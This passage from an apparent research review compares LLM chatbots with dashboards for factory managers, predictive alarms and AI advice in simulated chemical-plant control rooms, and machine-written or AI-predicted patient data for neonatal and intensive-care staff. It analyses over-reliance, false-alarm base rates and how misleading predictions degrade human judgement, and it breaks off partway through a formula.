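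The chatbot saved 37 seconds on the May question. On the other tasks its users were slower on average, though not reliably so. Part of its speed may come from the experiment, which gave managers the question in writing. In a real factory, they would have to put the question into words themselves. The 29 chatbot users who pasted some of the supplied text into the chat needed 308 seconds for the crew task, while the other 35 needed 440, with about the same accuracy. However, people who paste may be faster workers anyway.

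Figliè and colleagues had also expected the dashboard to be harder for managers who are less comfortable with data. They measured data literacy by asking the managers to rate their own skills on twelve questions. These ratings made no reliable difference to how the two tools compared on workload or time. Managers with low ratings did score 0.124 higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while the others did about equally well with both. However, the comparison the researchers had specified in advance, between managers with high and low ratings, showed no reliable difference. The chatbot's advantage for managers with low ratings is plausible enough to be worth studying again, this time with a proper skills test, because people are poor judges of their own abilities.

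### Why the chatbot's lead shrank

Figliè and colleagues explain the pattern with cognitive fit theory, which the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991. According to the theory, people solve a problem better when the form of the information matches the mental work the problem requires. The theory grew out of comparisons of graphs with tables, and hospitals face a similar choice between graphs and written summaries.

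By this argument, a factory manager who needs one fact can get it more easily by asking a chatbot than by searching through menus and charts. A dashboard is better for comparing many facts because it keeps the figures in view. A chatbot gives them one message at a time, so by the time the downtime of the fourth machine appears, the figure for the first has scrolled out of sight, and the manager has to remember it or scroll back. An older experiment by Speier and Morris (2003) fits this account. Participants answered more accurately with text queries on simple tasks and with a visual interface on complex ones.

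The argument is reasonable, but this experiment supports it only weakly. Bar charts are good for finding the highest of 31 days, so the theory would predict that the dashboard would do better on the May question. Instead, the chatbot did better on accuracy, workload and time. The researchers suggest that the task was so easy that the chart's benefit didn't make up for the effort of learning the dashboard. That may be true, but then that effort, rather than the theory, explains the result.

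Learning could explain much of the rest too, because the May question always came first. The dashboard was new to everyone, whereas most people already know how to type a question. Complexity tripled from the May question to the idle-machine task, but the dashboard users' workload stayed at 34 and their time rose by only about half, while the chatbot users' time more than doubled. If complexity were the main cause, the gaps between the tools should have changed most on the crew task, where complexity jumped from 9 to 31, but they did not change reliably on any of the three measures. The researchers chose the fixed order because the later tasks build on the earlier ones, and they concede that it mixes up complexity with practice. A manager who has used the same dashboard for years would probably benefit less from the chatbot, even on the May question.

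The particular dashboard also matters. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) used Zerynth's actual product in a laboratory study with 20 participants, most of them computer science students. On a task nearly the same as the idle-machine task, the chatbot users took about half as long as the dashboard users and scored higher. Participants described getting lost in the dashboard, and one zoomed in on a machine and could not find the way back. The managers, whose dashboard was simplified, showed no such difference.

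*A Comparative Evaluation of Natural Language and Dashboard Interfaces* found the opposite result on workload. In the study, 24 people used a chatbot and a commercial dashboard called RealFishPro to analyse real-time monitoring data. They were about equally accurate with both, but the chatbot was slower and more mentally demanding. The tasks were randomised, so practice is less likely to explain the difference. A company therefore can't assume that a chatbot will make its managers' work easier, and should try both tools with people who already know the dashboard.

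A chatbot can also print a table of all machines in one message, which removes much of the disadvantage the theory describes. The form of the answer may matter more than whether the manager typed a question to get it.

### Willingness to act on the answer

After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to act on information from their tool alone, after getting a colleague's second opinion, and after checking it with another analytical tool. Chatbot users rated themselves more likely to act than dashboard users did after checking with another tool, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the other two ratings.

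Figliè and colleagues conclude that outside verification may matter more for a chatbot than for a dashboard. The managers' answers are compatible with that. But it is at least as important that managers with the chatbot were about as willing as those with the dashboard to act on their tool alone, although a chatbot's answer is harder to inspect. Each manager saw only one tool, whereas the participants in the laboratory study used both. When asked which they would choose if they needed high confidence in the information, 18 of the 20 participants chose the dashboard, two chose both and nobody chose the chatbot alone. Yet 12 of the same 20 had rated the chatbot as more useful, and only two the dashboard. The participants were computer science students, who may be warier of LLMs than factory managers, so the difference between the studies cannot be attributed to using both tools alone.

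In the interviews, some participants said they had repeated a question to see whether the chatbot would give the same answer, and one felt more confident when they could see the raw data. Another praised the chatbot because "you don't even need to think about it", but using its answers without thinking is over-reliance.

All of these are stated intentions. Neither study measured over-reliance, because the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's answers and count how many people accepted them. The accuracy scores describe the manager and the chatbot together, so a manager with a low score may have either copied a wrong answer or overruled a right one. The researchers stored every conversation, so they could still compare the chatbot's answers with those the managers submitted.

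The setting probably affected behaviour as well. The managers were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and worked unsupervised for about 26 minutes. They could earn up to £1.50 extra for good performance. At work, a manager who has to justify a purchase to a finance director has more reason to check the information, and also knows the machines. Of the 234 eligible people who began the main study, 100 are missing from the analysis because they left early, ran out of time or failed the researchers' checks.

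### Checking an answer about idle machines

Suppose the idle-machine task involves three cutting machines (the numbers are invented). While idle, machine A used 200 kilowatt-hours over 100 hours, machine B used 240 over 60 hours, and machine C used 20 over 20 hours. The power-down is meant to save energy, so machine B is the right choice because it used the most energy while idle. The chatbot correctly identifies machine A as the one idle the longest, but wrongly recommends powering it down for that reason.

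In the chat, the manager could expose the error with one more message, asking for the idle hours and energy use of all cutting machines. The reply would show that B used more energy. This takes perhaps half a minute, but only a manager who suspects that something is missing will ask. The follow-up also won't reveal every mistake. If the LLM fetched data for August instead of September, it may do so again. The manager can ask which dates it used, but the same LLM writes the answer, which may also be wrong. A log of the function call would show the dates, if the chatbot displays it.

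The manager selects the machines and dates on the dashboard and so knows which ones the data cover. If the dashboard shows hours and energy side by side, the manager can see the conflict between A and B without already suspecting it. Managers in the experiment took three minutes on average to complete the whole task, so fully checking the chatbot's answer should take no longer. At $80 an hour, three minutes cost $4. If the wrong choice would forfeit $1,000 in savings, the check pays for itself when p × d, the chance that the answer is wrong and the check reveals it, exceeds 0.4%.

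The study's scoring formula would also have ranked machine A above machine B, by 0.91 to 0.75. The formula counts idle hours twice, because the energy total already reflects them. A manager who correctly put B first and A second would have lost about 6% of the credit.

Figliè and colleagues propose combining the tools, so that the chatbot answers a question and then opens the dashboard view with the figures behind the answer. To check the answer about the idle machines, a manager would then only need to read six numbers. Neither of their studies tested this, though half of the laboratory participants wanted both tools for complex tasks.

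## Predicted alarms and AI advice in chemical plant control rooms

In a chemical plant, a fault spreads while the operator thinks about it, so software that gives a warning or a diagnosis slightly sooner could help a great deal. Researchers have tested two such tools on simulated plants. Both made people faster, at least with simple faults, but neither reliably improved their decisions on hard ones.

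### One fault, many alarms

One weak pump can set off every alarm on a unit. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues simulated a depropaniser, a distillation tower that separates light hydrocarbons such as propane from heavier ones. A pump keeps the top of the tower cool by returning condensed liquid to it from a drum. Eight variables have alarms, but none of the alarms is for the pump. When the pump weakens, the temperature alarm for the top tray sounds after 24 seconds. The drum starts to overfill, and its level alarm sounds at 80 seconds. Then the lower trays heat up, the liquid at the bottom runs low, and the pressure alarm sounds at 253 seconds. By then all eight variables are outside their limits.

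The operator has to infer the cause from the alarms, and the order of the alarms does not always identify it. The same three alarms sound in the same order whether the tower loses its supply of hot oil or deposits build up in the heater that uses the oil. Only the oil flow reading distinguishes the two, because it drops to zero when the supply is lost. A loss of cooling water and a fouled condenser look identical because the unit has no sensor for cooling water, so the researchers accepted either answer.

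A refinery has many such units, and a fault in one can disturb the next, causing an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than people can read and sort them. At Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before an explosion on 24 July 1994, or one every 2.3 seconds. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously. According to Adhitya and colleagues, Britain's Health and Safety Executive named badly designed displays and poor alarm prioritisation among the main contributing factors.

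### Warnings half a minute ahead

Early Warning, the program that Adhitya and colleagues tested, predicts which alarms are about to sound. It adds them to the alarm list and shows them in a pane next to the recent alarms. In the experiment, 61 chemical engineering students watched the simulated depropaniser and picked the cause of each fault from nine options. Each student did two scored tasks with Early Warning and two without, in random order. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong cause in the right part of the unit earned half a point.

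| | With Early Warning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 124 s | 144 s |
| Median time to diagnosis | 101 s | 126 s |
| Accuracy, all students | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| Accuracy, best third | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy, weakest third | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The predictions came 28 seconds before the alarms on average, and the students reached a diagnosis about 20 seconds sooner, a statistically reliable gain. Overall accuracy fell, but the drop was not statistically reliable. The program may not have affected accuracy, but there is no sign that it improved it.

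Adhitya and colleagues convincingly explain this result by pointing out that the warnings contained the same information as the alarms, only earlier. With the weak pump, the first warning appeared at 10 seconds and the first alarm at 24. A student who believes that a hot top tray means a fouled condenser will still reach the wrong conclusion, but 14 seconds sooner.

The students tended to submit their answers earlier rather than use the extra seconds to look at more data. People who work faster often make more mistakes, and this may have happened to the weakest third. With Early Warning, they clicked on 3.8 charts per task instead of 5.75. A larger share of those clicks went to relevant variables (89% instead of 78%), but they probably still saw fewer relevant charts. Their drop in accuracy may be chance, however, because it is only borderline statistically significant given the published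 spread of the scores, and the researchers formed the groups after seeing the scores.

At the end, 77% of the students rated the predictions as helpful. The predictions did make them faster, but a plant that relied on such ratings could easily conclude that its operators were also diagnosing faults better.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a real control room. The students only named the fault and could not act on it, so the 20 seconds had no effect on the plant. All 19 predicted alarms also sounded, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a warning.

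### An AI system that recommends the next step

A tool that supplies new information, such as the likely cause, has a better chance of improving accuracy. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with 32 graduate students that tested a system for identifying the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

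A group of researchers around the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin, including Abbas and colleagues, built a more ambitious system for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. As a pump draws methanol out of the storage tank, nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls, and air may enter the tank and form a flammable mixture with the methanol vapour. In the worst case, the tank implodes.

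The AI system contains no LLM. Its first part is a dynamic influence diagram, a network that links the plant's readings to possible faults and possible actions. The researchers built it from expert knowledge and the physical equations of the equipment. It uses current and earlier readings to estimate how probable each fault is, and then calculates the expected utility (EU) of each action:

EU(action) = sum over all faults of U(action, fault) × P(fault, given the readings)

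U measures how good the result would be if the operator took that action and that fault were the real one. Suppose the readings suggest a 70% probability that the nitrogen valve has failed and a 30% probability that only its automatic controller has (all numbers in this example are invented). Switching to the backup supply has a utility of 100 in the first case and 60 in the second, where it works but is unnecessary. Adjusting the valve by hand has a utility of 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. The expected utilities are 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88 for switching to the backup and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30 for adjusting the valve, so the system recommends the backup. It then shows only the steps of the plant's procedure that apply at that moment.

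Some steps need an exact value, such as how far to open a valve. The second part, a set of reinforcement learning agents, provides it. These are programs that learn by trial and error, and each specialises in one fault. The influence diagram can give only a range. If the agent's value falls outside that range, the operator sees only the range. This is a sensible safeguard, since nobody can easily tell how the agent arrived at its value. It would probably not help if the diagram had identified the wrong fault, because the range and the choice of agent both depend on that diagnosis.

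The advice appears in a box on the operator's screen, sometimes before any alarm sounds. A button blinks when the advice changes. The operator presses it to accept, then adjusts the plant by hand.

### Clear gains on simple faults, none in the flood

In the main experiment, 92 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, trained for an hour and then handled three faults. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 87 of them. The volunteers were split into four groups, each with one more aid than the last. Group 1 had unsorted alarms and procedures on paper. Group 2 also had alarm priorities, with the plant's 80 alarms marked in red, orange or yellow (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). Group 3 read the procedures on screen, and Group 4 had the AI system as well.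 The AI's effect is therefore the difference between Groups 3 and 4.

- **Pressure control.** The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- **Nitrogen supply.** The main nitrogen supply fails. The backup starts slowly, so the participant also has to slow the methanol pump.
- **Alarm flood.** A temperature controller fails and the reactor may overheat. Only a worker out in the plant can repair the cooling, so the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, while many other alarms sound.

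With the first two faults, the AI group reacted sooner, restored the pressure faster and triggered fewer alarms. With the nitrogen supply fault, it also set the pump more accurately and had less serious consequences. In the alarm flood, the only statistically reliable difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms, which does not in itself correct a fault. That result is also weak, because the researchers made 34 comparisons, of which one or two would look reliable by chance. The gains in speed on the simpler faults are too clear to be due to chance.

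Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression, to estimate how likely each group was to succeed. The Bayesian network represents how the variables depend on each other, and the logistic regression adds up the effects of separate factors. For the pressure control fault, both models gave every group at least a 94% chance of success.

| Estimated probability of success | Group 1: no aids | Group 2: priorities | Group 3: plus screen procedures | Group 4: plus AI |
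|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supply, network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen supply, regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Alarm flood, network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Alarm flood, regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

For the alarm flood, the AI group ranks third in one model and first in the other. The regression's ranking deserves less weight. The regression has a single coefficient for the group, which suggests that the researchers entered the groups as the numbers 1 to 4. In such a model, each added aid changes the odds of success in the same direction in every scenario, so the regression could hardly show that the AI helped with one fault and did harm with another. The network can show this, but its estimates are based on about 21 people per group, and the gap between 36% and 31% amounts to one person.

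The evidence for the alarm priorities is better. In the flood, Group 2 kept the reactor under control for longer than Group 1 and failed less often. Colouring alarms by urgency requires no AI, and a plant that hasn't done it should probably do that first.

Quick reactions may matter less than they seem to. A participant's reaction time, the time until the first control action, did not help predict success in either model. The number of alarms was a strong predictor in both, though a participant who is losing control of the plant naturally triggers more of them.

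### Why the advice stopped helping

During the alarm flood, the advice was hard to follow because the reactor's temperature kept changing, and the agent's recommended cooling setting changed with it. Constant adjustments are easy for a program but difficult for a person who is also dealing with dozens of alarms. Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group's settings became less accurate and its workload rose. They suggest either letting the system make the adjustments itself or leaving operators to handle such situations without exact instructions. The first option would remove the person who might notice a wrong diagnosis.

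Advice from a human had a similar problem. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them managed to do so.

Another possible reason is that people with the AI system had less situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what the plant was doing, why, and what it would do next. Abbas and colleagues compared the AI group with the group that had the same screens without AI. (They report 47 participants in total but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.) Across the scenarios, the AI group reported a lower workload but scored lower on situation awareness, both in a questionnaire and in questions during the task. In the abstract, Abbas and colleagues write that awareness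 increased, but they describe a reduction in both the detailed results and the discussion.

A difference in timing weakens the comparison. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, note that the other groups answered the questions at set times, around minutes 6, 8 and 12, while the AI group answered them right after certain actions. This could have moved the scores in either direction. Still, the result is plausible. Eye tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures, and a person who follows correct instructions can do well for some time without understanding them. The lack of understanding becomes a problem when the instructions are wrong or too hard to carry out.

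Like the chatbot studies, the experiment did not measure over-reliance. Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended settings as correct and scored participants by how closely they followed them.

Some participants under-relied on the AI. Amazu and colleagues observed that several did not notice its suggestions immediately, and that many preferred the ordinary procedures on the screen. Some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to work through the full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. The AI showed a shortened version of the procedure, so the two could look different even when they agreed.

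People's reported trust in an AI also may not predict whether they follow its advice. Abbas and colleagues describe one participant who relied on the ordinary procedures and failed, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than another who had followed its advice. They suspect the first participant believed the AI would have done better.

### A commercial product that promises minutes

Chevron and TotalEnergies have piloted Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, an AI system for control rooms with a commercial launch in 2026. Honeywell, which makes plant control systems, claims the assistant warns operators 5 to 10 minutes before trouble. That is 10 to 20 times as long as the average warning in the Singapore experiment, and enough time to send someone to look at a pump.

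The figure comes from the vendor and leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know, including the number of false alarms, the number of upsets that arrive without a warning, and any effect on operators' decisions. An average warning time covers only the upsets that the system predicted, so a missed upset does not lower it. A system that issued a warning every ten minutes would warn operators before every upset, but the warnings would be useless to them.

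The benefit also depends on when the operators would have noticed the problem themselves. An experienced operator who is already watching a temperature rise gains little from a message about it. A fair test would compare shifts with and without the product and measure the number of upsets as well as the minutes of warning.

### Why most warnings would be false

Upsets are rare, so the base rate matters as much here as it did for the bearing alarms. Honeywell's claim includes no figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system checks every ten minutes whether an upset is coming, or about 1,000 times a week, and five of those checks are followed by a real upset. The system detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others.

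- True warnings per week: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False warnings per week: 995 × 0.02 = 19.9
- Share of warnings that are true: 4.5 / (4.5 + 19.9) = 18%

In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of upsets detected and f the false alarm rate, the share of true warnings is:

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, the false alarm rate affects the share of warnings that are true much more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would lift that share only from 18% to 20%, while halving the false alarm rate to 1% would lift it to 31%.

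Operators therefore get about 24 warnings a week, or one or two per 12-hour shift, and more than four in five are false. If true and false warnings come in random order, there is a 36% chance that the first five will all be false. An operator with that experience has good reason to think that the system doesn't work, and may start to silence its warnings without looking at them. This is disuse, a form of under-reliance in which the operator ignores correct warnings along with false ones.

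Disuse can be a mistake even when it is understandable. If answering a warning takes five minutes, operators spend about 27 minutes on average to find one real upset, which is well worth it if the upset would have shut down the plant. But they notice the time lost to every false warning immediately, while the benefit of a true one may be an upset that never happens. Operators also don't always have five minutes to spare. A plant that is starting up or recovering from a fault gives unusual readings, so false warnings may well be most frequent when operators are busiest.

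Neither simulator experiment tested this. The Singapore students saw only correct predictions, and the participants in Turin and Dublin abandoned the AI because of apparent conflicts with the procedures. False alarms are a familiar problem in real plants. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, US investigators noted that false alarms and false control indications were prevalent, according to Amazu and colleagues.

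### Fewer false alarms, more missed upsets

A prediction system usually calculates a probability and issues a warning when that probability exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false warnings but also some true ones. The table continues the invented example.

| | Low threshold | Medium threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsets detected | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 6% | 2% | 0.2% |
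| True warnings per week | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| False warnings per week | 59.7 | 19.9 | 2.0 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 8% | 18% | 60% |
| Missed upsets per week | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Raising the threshold from medium to high removes about 18 false warnings a week but also 1.5 true ones, or 12 false warnings for each upset missed. At five minutes per warning, that saves operators an hour of work for each missed upset. If operators answered every warning, the medium threshold would be better wherever an early warning of an upset is worth more than an hour of their time, as it would be in most plants.

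But suppose operators ignore half of the warnings at the medium threshold, because so many are false, and answer all of them at the high one. They would then respond to 2.25 upsets a week at the medium threshold and 3 at the high one. The high threshold would protect the plant better even though it detects fewer upsets. A vendor who reported only the detection rate would make the medium threshold look like the better choice.

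The high threshold also makes errors of omission more likely. When most warnings turn out to be true, operators may start to assume that no warning means no problem, although in this example two upsets a week arrive without one. The ordinary alarms still sound for those upsets, but operators may have stopped watching the trends that would have shown them the problem earlier.

A plant can measure its own false alarm and detection rates by running the system for a few weeks before showing operators its warnings. Since nobody acts on the predictions, they cannot change the outcomes, and the plant can count every warning and every upset. The false alarm rate becomes clear quickly because four weeks contain about 4,000 windows. The detection rate takes longer to measure because four weeks with five upsets each provide only 20 cases. If the system catches 18 of them, its true detection rate could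 plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

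## Nurses and doctors reading machine-interpreted monitor data

The factory and chemical plant experiments did not measure over-reliance. Intensive care offers a better test because hospitals keep past patients' sensor data and records of their outcomes, so researchers can replay real cases to doctors and nurses and score their responses. The BabyTalk project in Scotland used such cases to compare graphs with written summaries. A larger American study in 2025 measured how nurses' judgement changes when an AI prediction is badly wrong.

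### From monitor signals to a paragraph

Sensors on a newborn in intensive care measure heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, carbon dioxide and temperature. Seven signals recorded once a second produce about 19,000 readings in 45 minutes, and staff usually see them as line graphs. Some readings are artefacts, which reflect a problem with the sensor (such as a probe that has slipped off) rather than the state of the baby.

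Law, Freer and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, tested whether written summaries would help staff more than graphs. They showed 40 doctors and nurses half of the cases as graphs and half as text, and asked them to pick suitable actions from a list of 18. The staff chose more of the right actions with the text and were just as fast, but most said they preferred the graphs.

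Experts had written those summaries, and some took several hours to write, so no ward could use them routinely. BabyTalk, which ran until 2010, tried to automate the writing. Its first program, BT-45, used hand-built rules and no LLM. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, by Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, uses the example of a 40-minute recording to describe how it worked.

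1. **Detect.** BT-45 searches the signals for trends, spikes and artefacts. In the recording, one oxygen reading reached 19 kilopascals, which is too high to be real, so the program classed it as an artefact.
2. **Link.** It combines related events. Staff had tried three times to insert a line into a vein, and BT-45 turned the six log entries for this into one failed procedure.
3. **Rank.** Rules rate the medical importance of each event. The program drops most of the unimportant ones and groups the rest, mainly by cause.
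4. **Write.** It turns the remaining events into sentences.

The finished text reported that the baby's oxygen saturation had dropped to 65% at 13:50 and that, "as a result", staff had increased the oxygen supply. The log recorded only the times of these two events. BT-45 inferred the causal link between them, but the text presents it as part of the description.

### Scores with graphs, expert text and computer text

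van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, tested BT-45 with 35 doctors and nurses from the neonatal unit of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Each of them worked through 24 past cases, eight as graphs, eight as expert text and eight as computer text, with up to three minutes per case. The researchers did not tell them that a computer had written some of the texts. Participants again chose from 18 actions, which experts had sorted in advance into appropriate, neutral and potentially harmful ones for each case. The score was:

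score = (share of the appropriate actions chosen) − (share of the harmful actions chosen)

In the 40-minute recording, four actions were appropriate and 12 were potentially harmful. A nurse who chose two of the four and one of the 12 would score 2/4 − 1/12, or 0.42. Choosing actions at random would score 0 on average. The formula penalizes harm lightly, since an unnecessary blood transfusion would lower the score by 0.08, only a third of what one correct action adds.

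| Average score | Graphs | Expert text | Computer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The expert text did reliably better than the graphs when the researchers compared just those two, although the overall comparison of all three formats fell slightly short of statistical reliability. The computer text did about as well as the graphs. With 35 people, the researchers could have missed a real difference of a few hundredths in either direction, but the result is still respectable because the staff used graphs every day and had never seen BT-45's texts. Junior nurses appear to have gained most from the expert text, but the differences between the staff groups may be due to chance.

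The expert text also had an advantage unrelated to its format, because the three clinicians who wrote it also decided which actions were right. They avoided explicit medical conclusions, and a computer scientist checked the texts for any that remained, but writers who consider a cold foot important will still tend to mention it. Their choice of facts may therefore explain some of the expert text's 0.06 lead over the graphs. In a plant, a good summary would then depend heavily on someone who knows which facts matter for the decision.

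### Sensor faults that the summary left out

BT-45's results varied widely by type of case, which its overall score doesn't show. Reiter and colleagues grouped the cases by the main action each called for. In five of the eight groups, the computer text did about as well as the expert text or slightly better. It did much worse in the other three, and worst when staff needed to check the monitoring equipment (0.22 against 0.59 for the expert text).

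The cause was the ranking step. BT-45 correctly classified the impossible oxygen reading as a sensor error, but its rules ranked artefacts low in medical importance, so it left most of them out. The expert text mentioned several artefacts, and its readers could see that a sensor needed attention. Any program that cleans data before interpreting them should report signal quality separately, as the wind turbine software did.

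Reiter and colleagues could not find a simple fix. A list of sensor errors would distract staff when a baby needs treatment, so BT-45 would first have to determine whether the main problem was with the baby or the equipment. If it got this wrong, the whole text would emphasise the wrong things.

The omissions also made some texts confusing. In one, a baby's oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, two sentences later, "suddenly decreased to 9.3". In between, the reading had jumped to 19, but BT-45 left this out as an artefact. Both statements were correct, but readers complained that they made no sense together.

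Times could mislead as well. BT-45 labelled a series of events with the time of the first one. If the third attempt to insert the line had succeeded at 14:08, the text would have read that staff inserted it successfully at 13:53, after three attempts. In a plant, an engineer who compared such a time with the maintenance log could easily conclude that a repair came before the fault it was meant to fix.

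BT-45 also gave poor overviews. It usually described the temperatures of a baby's chest and toes in separate paragraphs, although the contrast between them is informative. The experts described them together, and summed up one baby as warm in the middle with slowly cooling feet. The experts also did better when the right decision was to do nothing, perhaps because a clear overview makes it easier to see that no action is needed.

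Reiter and colleagues tried to catch such faults by counting the events each computer text had in common with an expert's. The overlap was small, and texts with more overlap did not lead to better decisions relative to the expert text. A plant that scores AI reports by their resemblance to an engineer's may therefore learn little about how useful they are.

### Summaries on the ward, and the move to LLMs

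A later BabyTalk program, BT-Nurse, wrote partial summaries for nurses at shift change. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* (Hunter, Freer and colleagues, 2012) reports a two-month supervised trial on the Edinburgh ward. Nurses found 90% of the summaries understandable, 70% accurate and 59% helpful. The 20-point gap between understandable and accurate is worrying, because readers have little reason to doubt a summary that reads well. The researchers also had trouble with the ward's electronic data, which the hospital had stored for on-screen display rather than analysis. They expected a version fit for everyday use to need considerable engineering.

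Some newer hospital tools use LLMs and work from patient records rather than live monitor signals. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* evaluates LLM-assisted drafts of the summary that a neonatal unit writes when a baby leaves, checking each field against criteria set by clinicians. This helps find factual errors, but it does not show what a doctor would do after reading the draft. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records. Scientific American reports that, according to one physician, it found critical information in a cancer patient's records that helped a team reach a diagnosis. A single case does not show how often the tool misses such information.

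An LLM would probably fix much of BT-45's awkward prose. But if the ranking rules had already removed the sensor faults from the LLM's input, its text would omit them too, and the smoother writing would make the omission harder to notice.

### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

BabyTalk compared formats but did not test what happens when an interpretation is wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested this in an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025, which they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the scale ran from 0 to 10, and most of the students were undergraduates.

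Every participant saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. There were four versions of the display:

- **No AI.** The patient's data alone.
- **Prediction.** A percentage, shown as a solid red bar, for how likely the patient was to need emergency care.
- **Annotations.** Marks that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition.
- **Both.** The prediction together with the annotations.

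A rating was good if it was high for patients who later had an emergency and low for those who did not. Compared with working without AI, nurses performed 53 to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. This surprised the researchers, because the annotated data sometimes contradicted the prediction, so nurses could have caught the error by reading the annotations. Annotations alone influenced ratings in the same way as predictions, but less strongly.

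Some of the worst results came from routine cases that nurses handled well without AI but the algorithm predicted poorly. When nurses saw its misleading predictions, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, since their own judgement would have been enough to avoid the errors.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, but correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Both studies tested mainly beginners, who have less knowledge to check a wrong answer against.

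### What "120% worse" means

A 120% fall in performance sounds impossible, and neither Morey and colleagues' article nor Ohio State University's statement gives the formula. The number would make sense if performance were measured as the gap between the average rating for emergency patients and the average for the others, or as the error, which is the distance between a rating and the ideal one (10 for an emergency and 0 otherwise).

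Suppose that without AI, nurses give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4 (invented numbers). The gap between the two averages and the error for emergency patients are both 3 points. The table applies the published percentages to both measures.

| | No AI | Most accurate predictions | Most misleading predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups of patients | 3.0 | 4.6 to 5.0 | 0.1 to −0.6 |
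| Error for emergency patients | 3.0 | 1.4 to 1.0 | 5.9 to 6.6 |

If performance means the gap between the two groups' ratings, a 100% loss leaves nurses unable to distinguish the groups, and a 120% loss means they worry more about the safe patients than about those in danger. If performance means the error in the ratings, a 120% loss more than doubles it, and the emergency patient's rating falls from 7 to 3.4. Either result would be alarming on a ward, but neither means that 120% more patients would come to harm, because the nurses only rated patients and did not treat them.

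### Less effort or a changed judgement

Morey and colleagues argue that the prediction changed how the nurses thought about the case. They reject the explanation that nurses made less effort when given a prediction, and argue that the nurses did not consciously leave the decision to the AI either. They cite a further analysis suggesting that the nurses did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong.

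That evidence fits both explanations, because a nurse who looks at the red bar and then stops reading will also fail to recognise a wrong prediction. It is equally unclear why the annotations did not help. Nurses may have read them and given them too little weight, or may not have read them at all.

The results with annotations alone better support the researchers' interpretation. This display showed no verdict to copy, so nurses had to form their own, and misleading annotations still shifted their ratings in the wrong direction. But a nurse in a hurry might have read only the highlighted values, so these results do not rule out reduced effort.

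Researchers could measure effort directly, for example by recording how long nurses spent on each case or which data they looked at, as the depropaniser experiment did with chart clicks. A clearer test would have nurses rate each patient before and after seeing the prediction. If the first rating was accurate and the second inaccurate, a lack of effort could not be the main cause, because the nurse had already done the work.

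The right remedy for a control room depends on which explanation is correct. If operators look less carefully at the data, more time, fewer tasks or occasional checks on their work should help. If the prediction changes what the data seem to mean, even diligent operators are at risk, and telling them to stay alert will do little. The published evidence makes the second explanation plausible, but it is too early to dismiss the first.

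### How a good average hides severe failures

Suppose a prediction improves performance by 60% when it is right and reduces it by 110% when it is wrong. These are round numbers close to the study's results, and they ignore predictions that are only partly right. If m is the share of wrong predictions, the average change in performance is:

average change = (1 − m) × 60% − m × 110%

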